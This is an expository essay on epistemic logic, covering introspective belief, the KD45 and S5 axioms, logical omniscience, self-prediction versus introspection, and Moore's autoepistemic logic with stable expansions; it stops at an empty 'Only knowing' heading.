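# How models of limited reasoners represent an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs

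## Belief, introspection and limited reasoning: the basic concepts

An introspective belief is a belief that one does or does not hold some belief. A traveller who thinks "I do not know how to get there" has a closely parallel belief about her own knowledge. Introspective beliefs differ from ordinary beliefs about the world and from self-predictions, which are beliefs about what one will do or say. Logicians have studied beliefs about beliefs with formal tools since the 1950s, and economists and computer scientists later adopted the same tools. The standard models describe a reasoner with unlimited time and memory. Much of the later work is about what changes when the reasoner is finite.

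In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy defined a machine as introspecting "when it comes to have beliefs about its own mental state". His simple example was a program that checks whether it has a certain piece of information and asks for it if it does not.

Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, gives an example of why a machine would need this ability. A robot moves blocks around. Its knowledge base, the finite set of sentences from which its beliefs derive, contains three sentences: the black block is on the floor, the white block is on the floor, and the dotted block is on the black one. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted block. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but to do that it has to register that it does not know. Its knowledge base contains no sentence about a striped block, and the robot cannot reason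 from the absence of a sentence. It needs a further sentence about its own ignorance.

### The belief operator and possible worlds

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, has a notation for such sentences. If p is a sentence, Bp is the sentence "the agent believes p". Since Bp is also a sentence, B can apply to it again. BBp means that the agent believes that it believes p, and B¬Bp (with ¬ for "not") means that it believes that it does not believe p. An agent that believes it has no opinion about q satisfies B(¬Bq ∧ ¬B¬q), where ∧ means "and". This notation cannot express some introspective beliefs, such as "Some of my beliefs are false", which is about the agent's beliefs in general rather than a particular one. Bolander needs a richer language to express it, and paradoxes can arise in that language.

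The usual account of when Bp is true goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. A possible world is a way things might be, specified as finely as the language allows. An accessibility relation, which one can draw as arrows, leads from each world to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. Then Bφ is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that an arrow from w reaches. (The Greek letter stands for any sentence at all.)

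The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has an example about a woman named Zoe that needs only small changes to serve for belief. Zoe can hear a yard but cannot see it. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q "there is a dog in the yard". Two atomic sentences allow four worlds:

- w1: a hen and a dog
- w2: a hen and no dog
- w3: a dog and no hen
- w4: neither

Zoe hears clucking and concludes that there is a hen. The dog, if there is one, never barks, so she has no view about whether there is a dog. Suppose that she hears the same clucking in all four worlds, but that in w3 and w4 it comes from a recording. Then w1 and w2 are the worlds compatible with her beliefs whichever world she is in, and arrows run from each of the four worlds to those two.

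Let w2 be the actual world. Zoe believes p, because p is true at both w1 and w2. She does not believe q, because q is false at w2, and she does not believe ¬q, because q is true at w1. BBp is true at w2 because Bp is true at both w1 and w2, since the arrows from each lead to this same pair of worlds. B¬Bq is true for the same reason. Suppose instead that the actual world is w4, where the yard is empty and a recording is playing. The arrows have not changed, so Zoe still believes there is a hen in the yard, and she is wrong. Her beliefs about what she believes are still all correct. The arrangement of the arrows alone explains why she can be wrong about the yard but not about her own beliefs.

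### The axioms and what they require

Logicians sort models of this type by the general principles that hold in them. Five principles matter most for belief. Their names are historical labels with little meaning of their own.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | Whoever believes "if φ then ψ" and believes φ also believes ψ | None |
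| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Nobody believes both a sentence and its negation | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| T | Bφ → φ | Whatever one believes is true | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | Positive introspection: whoever believes φ believes that they believe φ | Transitive: if arrows run from x to y and from y to z, one runs from x to z |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Negative introspection: whoever does not believe φ believes that they do not believe φ | Euclidean: if arrows run from x to y and from x to z, one runs from y to z |

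An axiom holds under every assignment of truth values to the atomic sentences exactly when the arrows meet the condition beside it. For axiom 4, suppose the agent believes φ at x, and let y be any world reachable from x and z any world reachable from y. By transitivity, there is an arrow from x to z, so φ is true at z. Since z was any world reachable from y, the agent believes φ at y. Since y was any world reachable from x, the agent believes at x that it believes φ. For axiom 5, suppose the agent does not believe φ at x. Then some arrow leads from x to a world z where φ is false. For any world y reachable from x, there is an arrow from y to z by the Euclidean condition, so the agent does not believe φ at y either. The agent therefore believes at x that it does not believe φ.

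The usual logic of ideal belief, KD45, includes every axiom in the table except T, which it omits because people believe false things. D keeps their beliefs consistent, and 4 and 5 give them complete access to what they believe. Zoe's model satisfies the four remaining axioms but fails T because w3 and w4 have no arrows to themselves. In *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, Reichgelt (1989) already described a consensus on KD45 among artificial intelligence researchers.

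Nobody can know a falsehood, so the logic of knowledge adds T back, which gives the logic S5. The arrows then connect worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Every world has an arrow to itself, all arrows run both ways, and if arrows lead from one world to a second and from the second to a third, an arrow also leads directly from the first to the third. Reichgelt notes that this treats knowledge as true belief and that many philosophers would also require justification.

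S5 is popular but contentious. Hintikka accepted positive introspection for knowledge but rejected negative introspection. On his view, a situation in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to its present one, but the present situation is not an alternative to that one, because the agent knows less in it. Some arrows therefore run only one way, whereas T and 5 together require every arrow to run both ways. The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejected even positive introspection for knowledge, using an argument based on slightly inexact observation.

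Combining the two logics also creates a problem. Suppose that an agent believes whatever it knows, which seems harmless, and that it believes it knows φ but does not. By negative introspection for knowledge, the agent knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not know φ. These two beliefs contradict each other, which D rules out, so no agent can be mistaken in believing that it knows something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Frans Voorbraak in 1993. Real people do sometimes make this mistake, so at least one of the assumptions must be false for them.

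### Logical omniscience

In all of these models, the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. This property is called logical omniscience, and it does not depend on introspection. Suppose the agent believes every sentence in some set Γ, and φ follows logically from Γ. Every world that an arrow reaches makes all of Γ true, so it makes φ true as well. By the rule for B, the agent believes φ. The agent also believes every logical truth, because logical truths follow from the empty set.

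For example, leaving the clucking aside, suppose a neighbour tells Zoe that there is a hen or a dog in the yard, and that if there is a hen, there is also a dog. She believes both statements. The first excludes w4 and the second excludes w2. There is a dog in both remaining worlds, w1 and w3, so the model makes Bq true. A person would reach this conclusion by considering two cases, hen and no hen, and seeing that each leads to a dog. The model doesn't represent this step, so Zoe counts as believing the conclusion as soon as she accepts the two statements.

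This hardly matters with two short sentences, but with the axioms of a mathematical theory it means that anyone who accepts the axioms believes every theorem, including those nobody has yet proved. Hintikka himself wrote in 1962 that one may not infer that a person knows q merely because q follows from something the person knows, since the person may fail to see the connection. Klassen (2015), in *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, quotes a sharper objection from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that for a deductively omniscient agent any kind of computation is "unintelligible as an activity". An agent that already has all the answers has no reason to work anything out. A limited reasoner is an agent that needs time or memory to work things out, so a model that cannot represent this activity cannot describe one.

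Weakening the introspection axioms does not avoid omniscience, because the argument for omniscience used only the rule for B, and axiom K holds for any arrangement of the arrows. Keeping positive introspection adds another error. If Zoe has not yet put the two statements together, it is already wrong to describe her as believing that there is a dog. Axiom 4 then implies that she also believes that she believes it. If asked whether she has an opinion about the dog, she would correctly say no, but according to the model she would be wrong about her own mind.

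### Explicit and implicit belief

Hintikka mentioned, but did not favour, another reading of his operator, on which it picks out what follows from the agent's knowledge and not the knowledge itself. The computer scientist Hector Levesque adopted the idea in 1984 and gave the two notions separate names. An explicit belief is one the agent has available, either stored or derived within its limits. An implicit belief is anything that follows logically from the explicit beliefs, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Zoe explicitly believes the neighbour's two statements, but until she combines them, she believes only implicitly that there is a dog.

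The possible-worlds model is unobjectionable as a logic of implicit belief. An agent's implicit beliefs are defined as the consequences of its explicit beliefs, so the agent is logically omniscient by definition. But B then no longer describes what the agent can use. For example, Bolander's robot might store the sentences "the dotted block is on the black block" and "if one block is on another, the second is not on the first". It follows that the black block is not on the dotted block, but a robot that only looks up stored sentences could not answer a question about this.

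What counts as an explicit belief depends on what the agent is assumed to be able to do. Bolander counts only the axioms in the agent's knowledge base as explicit beliefs, and treats everything else the agent could prove from them as implicit. Positive introspection fits badly with this strict standard, because an agent that stored p would also have to store Bp ("I believe p"), then BBp, and so on without end, which no finite memory allows. If explicit belief also covers what the agent can quickly derive on demand, the agent avoids this problem by storing p and deriving Bp when the question comes up.

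### Who holds the belief about the belief?

A formula such as Bp can be a theorist's statement about an agent or a sentence that the agent itself has and reasons with, and the two are easy to confuse. Bolander calls these the external and the internal view of a logical theory, and uses McCarthy's example of a thermostat. An engineer may find it useful to ascribe to a thermostat the belief that the room is too cold, and may write a theory in which that ascription is a theorem, even if nothing inside the thermostat represents the sentence "the room is too cold".

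If the engineer's theory also contains axiom 4, it follows that the thermostat believes that it believes the room is too cold. The inference is formally valid, but it doesn't show that the thermostat introspects, because the second B reflects the engineer's choice of axioms and corresponds to nothing in the thermostat. For the robot with the blocks, it matters in practice whether a belief about its own beliefs corresponds to something in the machine. An observer can see that the robot has no information about the striped block, and can truthfully write ¬Bs, where s gives the block's position. But the robot will ask for help only if something equivalent to ¬Bs is among its own beliefs, so that the observer could also write B¬Bs. Negative introspection guarantees the step from ¬Bs to B¬Bs in the ideal case, but in a real machine somebody has to build a mechanism that makes it.

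### Not believing something yet

Such a mechanism searches for the sentence and, if it is not there, reports that the agent does not believe it. This tells a limited reasoner what it believes now, but not what it could come to believe by thinking further. Just after Zoe has heard the neighbour's two statements, for example, she has not worked out that there is a dog. She can easily find out that she does not yet believe it, but she would have to do some of the thinking to find out that she could come to believe it.

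Suppose instead that the neighbour had said "if there is a dog there is also a hen". Together with "there is a hen or a dog", this implies that there is a hen but leaves open whether there is a dog, so Zoe could not reach q however long she reasoned. In either case, if she looks for q among her beliefs before she starts to reason, she does not find it.

Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026), in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, build their account around the difference between not believing q and being unable to come to believe q by reasoning. They index beliefs by the reasoning effort needed to reach them. If an agent has not reached q with a given effort, they hold that it should believe, with that same effort, that it has not reached q. It should have no belief about whether more effort would lead it to q, because settling that would take the reasoning it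 has not done. The difference disappears for a logically omniscient agent, which already believes everything it could reach by reasoning.

People rely on the difference in ordinary inferences. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Robert Moore, a man concludes that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one, and he knows of none. On the implicit reading, he would have to check that nothing he believes implies that he has an older brother to establish that he knows of none, and this could take a very long search. Klassen suggests that people normally mean something closer to "if I had an older brother, it would be obvious to me". Then a brief search that finds nothing is enough. Zoe could learn nothing about the dog from the same brief search, because she has no reason to think that a dog in the yard would be obvious to her.

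## How a belief about one's beliefs differs from a prediction of one's behaviour

Zoe hears clucking and believes there is a hen in the yard. Her neighbour is walking over to ask her about it. She might now form an introspective belief, "I believe there is a hen in the yard", and a self-prediction, "when he asks, I will say there is a hen". People mostly say what they believe, so the two are usually true together, but different things make them true. The introspective belief is true if Zoe believes now that there is a hen, whatever happens next. The prediction is true only if she later says so, which depends on more than her belief. She may keep the hen secret because the neighbour complains about noise, he may leave before she answers, or she may be distracted and say the wrong thing. Any of these would make the prediction false but leave the introspective belief true.

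Sq stands for "the agent will say yes when asked whether q". None of the standard logics of belief contains the principle Bq → Sq. Adding it would require further premises about the agent's honesty, the time it has and how often it makes mistakes. The converse fails too, since people say yes to things they do not believe. An agent could therefore satisfy both introspection axioms and still predict its own behaviour poorly.

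A person can also have a false belief about her own attitude and still predict her behaviour accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes Kate, whose therapist tells her that she resents her mother. She trusts him and believes it, but he is mistaken. Kate might still predict quite accurately how she will behave at her mother's house on Sunday, because she remembers how previous Sundays went.

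### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is very odd to say "there is a hen in the yard, but I don't believe there is". The sentence is not a contradiction. If Zoe says it, it could still be true, because there could be a hen in the yard that she has no beliefs about. Her neighbour could then truly say "there is a hen in the yard, but Zoe doesn't believe there is", and Zoe could later say the same of herself in the past tense. The sentence is odd only in the first person and present tense. Robert Moore, who devised the older-brother example, took this puzzle as a sign of what is peculiar to a system that reasons about its own beliefs. Robert Moore (1985) points out in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* that researchers had by then paid much attention to reasoning about other agents' beliefs, where the puzzle does not arise.

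The axioms for belief explain the oddity. Suppose an agent believes p ∧ ¬Bp.

1. It believes p, because p follows from the conjunction.
2. It believes ¬Bp, for the same reason.
3. From step 1 and positive introspection, it believes Bp.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give it a belief and the negation of that belief, which axiom D rules out.

So the sentence can be true, but no agent that satisfies these axioms can believe it. Such an agent cannot believe the variant "p, but I believe that not p" either, for a similar reason. It would have to believe that it believes both p and ¬p, while also believing axiom D, under which no agent believes both.

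Zoe can sensibly think "There is a hen in the yard, but I will not tell the neighbour so" (p ∧ ¬Sp), whereas it would be odd for her to think "There is a hen in the yard, but I don't believe there is" (p ∧ ¬Bp). If believing that one believes p were the same as predicting that one will say p, the two thoughts should be equally odd.

The derivation also shows how a limited reasoner could end up in a state that an ideal one could not, because the derivation takes several steps and an agent may not have carried them out. For example, Bolander's robot might search for the striped block's position, find nothing, and store the sentence "I do not know where the striped block is". Its camera might then add the position to the knowledge base. Until something deletes the old sentence, the robot stores both the position and a denial that it has any belief about the position. Together these form Moore's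 sentence, and the robot may ask a question that it could have answered itself.

People seldom get into this state about simple matters, and one explanation is how they answer questions about their beliefs. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the international situation, not her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because the person looks through the question about belief to a question about the world. If Zoe works out whether she believes there is a hen by working out whether there is a hen, she will not conclude both that there is one and that she doesn't believe it. To predict what she will tell the neighbour, she also has to consider other things, such as how well they get on.

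### Two agents that give the same answer

Agent A is a question-answering program that stores the sentence q. Agent B is another that stores p and "if p then q". B derives q whenever someone asks about it, then deletes the result to save memory. Both programs log their answers, and both have always answered yes when asked whether q is true. Each predicts from its log that it will say yes next time, and both predictions are correct. But before the next question comes, A believes q explicitly, while B believes it only implicitly. If both programs also contained the sentence "I explicitly believe q", it would be true in A and false in B.

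B predicts its answer from the log of its past behaviour, so its beliefs about q stay as they were. If B had predicted its answer by running the derivation instead, it would have produced q and believed it explicitly from then on.

The two agents behave alike only as long as B has time to reason and nobody changes its premises:

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to look up a sentence but not to derive one | Says yes | Gives no answer |
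| The agent learns that p is false and deletes it | Still says yes | Stops saying yes |
| The agent also stores "if q then r", and may take one step of inference to reach r | Reaches r | Does not reach r |

Whether B explicitly believes q depends on how much inference the standard of explicit belief allows. If the standard counts whatever an agent can derive in one step, B believes q. If B instead needs a chain of a thousand conditionals to get from p to q, it does not believe q by that standard, though it will still eventually answer yes and its log will still support that prediction. Any standard that limits effort will separate the two agents once the chain is long enough, however well both predict their answers.

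### The dispositional reply

Some philosophers would deny that the example shows a difference in belief, because they think that to believe q is just to be disposed to act and answer as though q were true. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find an early version of this view in the work of Frank Ramsey. He rejected the idea that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling, and proposed to measure it by "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Somebody who goes to the station is in effect betting that a train will run. Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, except that they are always present to observe their own behaviour.

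If the only relevant disposition is to say yes eventually, then A and B both believe q and differ only in how they were built. But a dispositionalist has no reason to count only that disposition. An agent can also be disposed to say yes at once, to use q as a premise, and to keep accepting q after giving up p. A has all three of these dispositions and B has none of the three. The dispositionalist then has to say how many of them an agent needs, and how fast it must be, to count as believing q. The same question about effort arose for explicit belief.

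Even if one accepts the reply in its simplest form, introspective beliefs are not self-predictions. A disposition is something an agent has now, as a glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it. Zoe can be disposed to say that there is a hen and yet not say so, because the neighbour never arrives or because she has decided to lie. Dispositions to act also depend on goals. Believing that a lever opens a door disposes an agent to pull it only if the agent wants the door open. "I believe q" would therefore be a claim about what the agent would do given certain goals and enough time, while "I will say yes" would be a claim about what it actually does. The dispositional view can erase the difference between A and B, but not the difference between introspective beliefs and self-predictions. The view matters more when an observer ascribes beliefs to a system from outside.

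### Self-prediction without introspection

Economists have a precise model of self-prediction that contains no beliefs about beliefs. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, study people who must do a task exactly once before a deadline. Each day the person can do it or wait, and she cannot bind herself to a later day. She also has a bias towards the present. If u is her utility on a given day, then on day t she tries to maximise

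u(t) + β[u(t+1) + u(t+2) + … + u(T)],

where T is the last day and β is a number between 0 and 1. (The full model also has an ordinary discount factor, which they set to 1 for simplicity.) With β below 1, she gives every future day less weight than today. Tomorrow she will do the same again, so her preferences about what to do tomorrow change when tomorrow comes.

A present-biased person's choice today depends on what she expects to do later. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two extreme cases, people who have the same preferences and differ only in their predictions. The naive person believes that from tomorrow onwards she will act without any present bias, while the sophisticated person knows that she will be as biased tomorrow as she is today.

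Suppose that a task costs 5 today, 6 tomorrow and 7.2 on the last day, that the reward comes later and is the same in every case, and that β is 0.7. The costs then look like this:

| When the person does the task | Cost as weighed today | Cost as weighed tomorrow | Cost as weighed on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | – | – |
| Tomorrow | 4.2 | 6 | – |
| Last day | 5.04 | 5.04 | 7.2 |

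The naive person expects to do the task tomorrow, because 6 is less than 7.2 and she thinks she will compare those two numbers then. Today she weighs tomorrow's 6 at 4.2, which is less than 5, so she waits. The next day she compares 6 with 5.04 and waits again, so she does the task on the last day, when its full weight is 7.2. The sophisticated person works backwards. She can tell that tomorrow she would compare 6 with 5.04 and put the task off. Waiting today would therefore mean doing it on the last day, which she weighs at 5.04. That is more than 5, so she does it now.

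A correct prediction does not always stop her from delaying. If β were 0.69, the last day's cost would count as 4.97 today, and she would wait even though she knew she would end up bearing the full cost of 7.2. In this example the two types act differently only when β is between about 0.694 and 0.833. Accurate self-prediction can even leave her worse off when the reward is immediate and waiting would bring a better one. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a single free cinema ticket and four Saturdays, on which the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. With β at one half, the naive person sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person foresees that she would use the ticket on the third Saturday if she still had it, and therefore on the second, so she sees the film worth 3 on the first.

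The naive person is wrong about her future behaviour, but the model does not imply that she is wrong about her own mind. She could falsely believe that she will do the task tomorrow, correctly believe that she believes this, and still satisfy every axiom of KD45, since that logic allows false beliefs. Perfect introspection would let her know what she expects to do, but it would not make that expectation correct.

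### Can one predict a choice while making it?

The sophisticated person predicts what she will do tomorrow, but it is controversial whether she can also predict what she will do today while she is still deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts predicting that one will lose a game with deciding to lose it. Both leave a person with a view of her future, but deciding answers the question "whether to lose", which is not really a question about anybody. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and later Isaac Levi, concluded that someone choosing among options should not assign credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) to them at all. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, calls this the strong thesis. The weak thesis says only that she cannot give any option a probability of 0 or 1. Most defenders apply both theses only to the present choice,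 so they do not dispute the sophisticated person's predictions about tomorrow.

Spohn's main argument relies on the connection between credences and bets. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains. Suppose a diner values white wine at 12 and red at 10, and is offered bets on her own ordering red. One bet costs 7 and pays 10, a gain of 3. Red is then worth 13 to her, so she buys the bet and orders red. Another costs 0.1 and pays 1, a gain of 0.9. Red would then be worth only 10.9, so she declines the bet and orders white. She has agreed to pay 70 per cent of the prize in one case and refused to pay 10 per cent in the other. The size of the gain explains both choices, but no single credence in "I will order red" can.

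Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument. The diner prefers white, so she would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that she will order white, because she can order it and collect. If such bets measure her credences, she is certain that she will order white. But Levi holds that an act is not an option for her if she is certain she will not perform it. White is then her only option, and since the same holds for every choice, principles of rational choice would never exclude anything. Levi gives up the credences to avoid this result. He claims only that they would be of no use in deliberation, not that having them would be incoherent.

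Critics of the thesis reject the assumption that bets measure credences in these cases. Rabinowicz holds that a bet is a bad measure of the probability a person had before it was offered if the offer changes how likely the event is. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, points out that he is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He also gives reasons for allowing the credences. A diner who is still choosing can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. If a man believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, having no credence about going would leave him with no credence about her worrying.

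Hájek also objects that the diner can be certain she will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational. She may need time to work that out, and until she does, for all she knows, she could choose any of the options. Levi's argument therefore works best for a logically omniscient agent, which does not need to deliberate, and is much weaker for a limited reasoner that does.

James Joyce's reply, which Liu and Price discuss at length, is that agents need beliefs about their own decisions to see their acts as under their control. These beliefs are unusual because they tend to make themselves true. As an option looks better to the agent, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that this account turns decisions into beliefs that people can form at will, without explaining how they can do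 so. Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, since what Joyce calls a partial belief about one's decision is what others would call a half-formed intention.

Joyce and Levi do agree that "I will probably do it, so I should" is bad reasoning. Vavova similarly describes the thesis as a ban on taking such predictions into account in deliberation, which someone could accept without denying that the credences exist. Even this ban may be too strict for people with weak wills. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no good argument for a complete ban, but holds that the standards of an ideally strong-willed person still apply to some extent to everyone else.

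### Is there a parallel problem for introspective beliefs?

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that the difficulty about choices is one case of a broader difficulty that also affects beliefs. They rely on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of transparency. When someone is making up her mind about p, the question "do I believe p?" becomes "what am I to believe about p?", and she answers it by looking for reasons to think that p is true. Meanwhile, she does not treat her existing beliefs as evidence about herself. In one of their examples, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon pacing the garden, thinking. It would be misleading to report her credence that afternoon as 75 per cent, and there is no new figure to report until she has finished thinking.

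The betting argument does not carry over so easily to beliefs about one's own beliefs. The diner can win a bet on ordering red by doing so, but Miss Marple cannot win a bet on believing that the butler did it just by deciding to believe it. A reward might make her think harder, which could lead her to the belief if the evidence supports it, but would not help if the evidence left the matter open. Levi's argument does not apply here either, because it depends on keeping several options open, and an agent can be certain of what it now believes without losing any options.

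The remaining problem is that an agent can form a belief in the course of answering whether it holds it. Suppose someone asks agent B whether it believes q, and B answers in the transparent way, by considering whether q is true. B derives q and reports that it believes q. The report is true when B makes it, but would have been false when the question was asked. A logically omniscient agent would already have believed q, so considering the question would not have changed its beliefs.

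B could avoid this by searching its store before it starts to reason and recording the result. A second process could even search the store while the first one reasons. Liu and Price accept that such arrangements are possible. In their example, a machine that makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it cannot estimate the odds during the toss, but a machine that tosses a separate coin can. Following Moran, however, they would not count a separate predictor as part of the agent unless it shared responsibility for the agent's conclusions. This restriction seems unnecessary for a theory of what is in B's store. A record that q was absent when the question arrived is correct whichever part of the machine produced it, though B has an introspective belief that q was absent only if it can use the record in its own reasoning.

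## The ideal case: an agent with complete access to its own beliefs

An agent with unlimited time and memory could draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs and tell which conclusions it would never reach. Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, developed in the early 1980s, describes what such an agent would believe. Moore meant it as a standard that rational agents should come closer to as their time and memory grow, and did not think it was a plausible model of any finite agent.

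The logic adds one symbol, L, to ordinary propositional logic. Lp means "I believe p", so L is like B, except that it always refers to the beliefs of the agent whose theory contains it. In Moore's original definition, Lp is true exactly when p is in T, the set of all sentences that the agent believes. This definition doesn't use arrows between worlds.

### Stable sets

Moore took from Stalnaker three conditions that T should meet if the agent is ideally rational:

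1. T contains everything that follows from it by propositional logic, where sentences such as Lp count as atomic.
2. If φ is in T, so is Lφ.
3. If φ is not in T, then ¬Lφ is in T.

Stalnaker called such a set stable, because the agent has no further conclusions to draw. Conditions 2 and 3 are positive and negative introspection. If T is consistent, they also exclude mistakes about what the agent believes. If T contains Lφ, it must contain φ, because otherwise condition 3 would add ¬Lφ, which contradicts Lφ. If T contains ¬Lφ, it cannot contain φ, because condition 2 would then add Lφ.

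The agent can still be wrong about the world, though it always believes it is right. Every stable set T contains Lφ → φ ("if I believe φ, then φ is true") for every φ. If φ is in T, the conditional follows from φ, and if φ is not in T, then ¬Lφ is in T and the conditional follows from that.

Moore also proved that two stable sets with the same objective sentences (those that do not mention belief) are identical. An ideal agent's beliefs about the world therefore determine all its beliefs about its beliefs, however many L's they contain.

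But a stable set can contain beliefs that the agent has no reason to hold. Kurt Konolige gave an example in 1992. Suppose the agent's only premise is p ∨ q, say "there is a hen or a dog in the yard". One stable set that contains this premise also contains p, Lp, LLp and so on. The agent is then sure that there is a hen, and knows that it is sure, although it has no evidence for a hen rather than a dog.

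### The fixed-point equation

Moore therefore required the agent's beliefs to come from its premises. Let A be the set of premises, and let Cn(X) be everything that follows from X by propositional logic. T is a stable expansion of A if

T = Cn( A ∪ {Lφ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T} ).

The brackets contain the premises and a complete, correct report of what the agent believes and what it does not. T must contain exactly what follows from these together. Because T appears on both sides of the equation, one has to guess a T, compute the right-hand side from it, and check whether the result equals the guess. If it does, that T is a fixed point.

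Suppose the premise is p ∨ q and we guess the stable set that contains p. The right-hand side includes p ∨ q and Lp, but p does not follow from them because Lp only means that the agent believes p, so the guess fails. The guess that succeeds contains p ∨ q, ¬Lp and ¬Lq, so the agent believes that there is a hen or a dog but has no belief about which.

Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle had proposed a similar logic in 1980 that lacked the reports of what the agent does believe, and Moore traced most of its oddities to that omission. Without these reports, an agent can consistently hold both p and ¬Lp, the combination in G. E. Moore's paradox. The reports rule this out because an agent that believes p must also believe Lp, which contradicts ¬Lp.

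If all the premises are objective, there is exactly one expansion. Premises that mention belief can have more than one. Suppose a patient's only premise is that the treatment will help her if she believes it will, written Lp → p, where p is "the treatment will help me". If we guess that she does not believe p, then p does not follow from ¬Lp and the premise, so the guess is confirmed. If we guess that she does believe p, then p follows from Lp and the premise, so that guess is confirmed too. The premise therefore has two expansions, and nothing in it favours either.

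Now suppose her only premise is ¬Lp → p, "if I do not believe the treatment will help, it will". If she does not believe p, she can infer p from ¬Lp, so she should believe it. If she does believe p, she no longer has ¬Lp to infer it from, and nothing else supports it. This premise has no expansion, so an ideal agent with no other premises could not settle on any set of beliefs.

A logic normally assigns one set of theorems to a set of axioms, so it is unclear what the theorems should be when there are several expansions or none. Moore gives one answer for the agent and another for an outside observer. The agent could reasonably hold any of the expansions as its complete set of beliefs. An observer who knows just the premises and that the agent is ideally rational can infer only that the agent holds the beliefs that all the expansions share.

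### Expansions as sets of worlds

A stable set is infinite, since it contains LLp, LLLp and so on whenever it contains p. Moore soon found a more manageable way to describe an ideal agent's beliefs, using the set W of worlds compatible with them. He counted Lφ as true when φ is true in every world in W. In Zoe's model, for example, the arrows from all four worlds lead to the same two, so W can replace the arrows by listing just those two worlds. Moore proved that every stable set corresponds to some W, and that every W gives a stable set.

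Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, put the test for an expansion in these terms. One takes a candidate W, uses it to decide which sentences beginning with L are true, and then collects every world at which the premises hold. The candidate is an expansion if this collection is W again. With a single atomic sentence p there are two worlds and so four candidates:

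| Candidate W | Worlds collected for Lp → p | Worlds collected for ¬Lp → p |
|---|---|---|
| Both worlds (no opinion about p) | Both | Only the p-world |
| Only the p-world (believes p) | Only the p-world | Both |
| Only the ¬p-world (believes ¬p) | Both | Only the p-world |
| No worlds (believes everything) | Only the p-world | Both |

With the premise Lp → p, the test returns the first two candidates unchanged, so these are the premise's two expansions. With ¬Lp → p, the test returns no candidate unchanged, so there is no expansion. An agent with this second premise that revised its beliefs by applying the test repeatedly would alternate forever between having no opinion about p and believing p.

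### Default conclusions from introspection

People who hear only that Tweety is a bird usually assume that Tweety can fly, but give up the assumption if they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary logic cannot represent this directly, because in ordinary logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when a new premise can remove a conclusion.

Autoepistemic logic represents the assumption with a premise about the agent's own beliefs. Let b be "Tweety is a bird" and f "Tweety can fly". The premise is

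b ∧ ¬L¬f → f,

or "if Tweety is a bird and I do not believe that Tweety cannot fly, then Tweety can fly". An agent with only this premise and b has no way to derive ¬f. Its expansion therefore contains ¬L¬f, and f follows. If the agent then learns that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin can fly, it derives ¬f and, by introspection, L¬f. The condition in the premise no longer holds, so the agent loses its reason for believing f.

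The agent has not had to give up any premise, because the sentence ¬L¬f was true of its old beliefs and is false of its new ones. Moore compares this to "I am hungry", which can be true when a person says it at one time and false at another.

Moore distinguished autoepistemic reasoning from reasoning with "most birds can fly". If Tweety is an ostrich and the agent has not heard of ostriches, reasoning from "most birds can fly" leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The autoepistemic agent also reaches a false conclusion, but one of its premises is false, because that premise implies that the agent already knows of any reason Tweety could not fly. The man who concludes that he has no older brother relies on a similar but much more plausible premise.

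The difference affects which conclusions are reasonable. Denecker and colleagues use the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. Most Republicans are hawks, most Quakers are doves, and nobody is both a hawk and a dove. Writing the two generalisations as premises about what the agent does not believe produces two expansions, one in which Nixon is a hawk and another in which he is a dove. Denecker and colleagues think it would be more rational to draw neither conclusion, and this seems right, since at least one generalisation must fail for Nixon and nothing indicates which. They also give an example where the introspective premise is exactly right. If a customs database records the nationality only of passengers who are not American, then a passenger with no recorded nationality is American. The rule for making entries guarantees this inference, so it requires no assumption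 about what is typical.

### Only knowing

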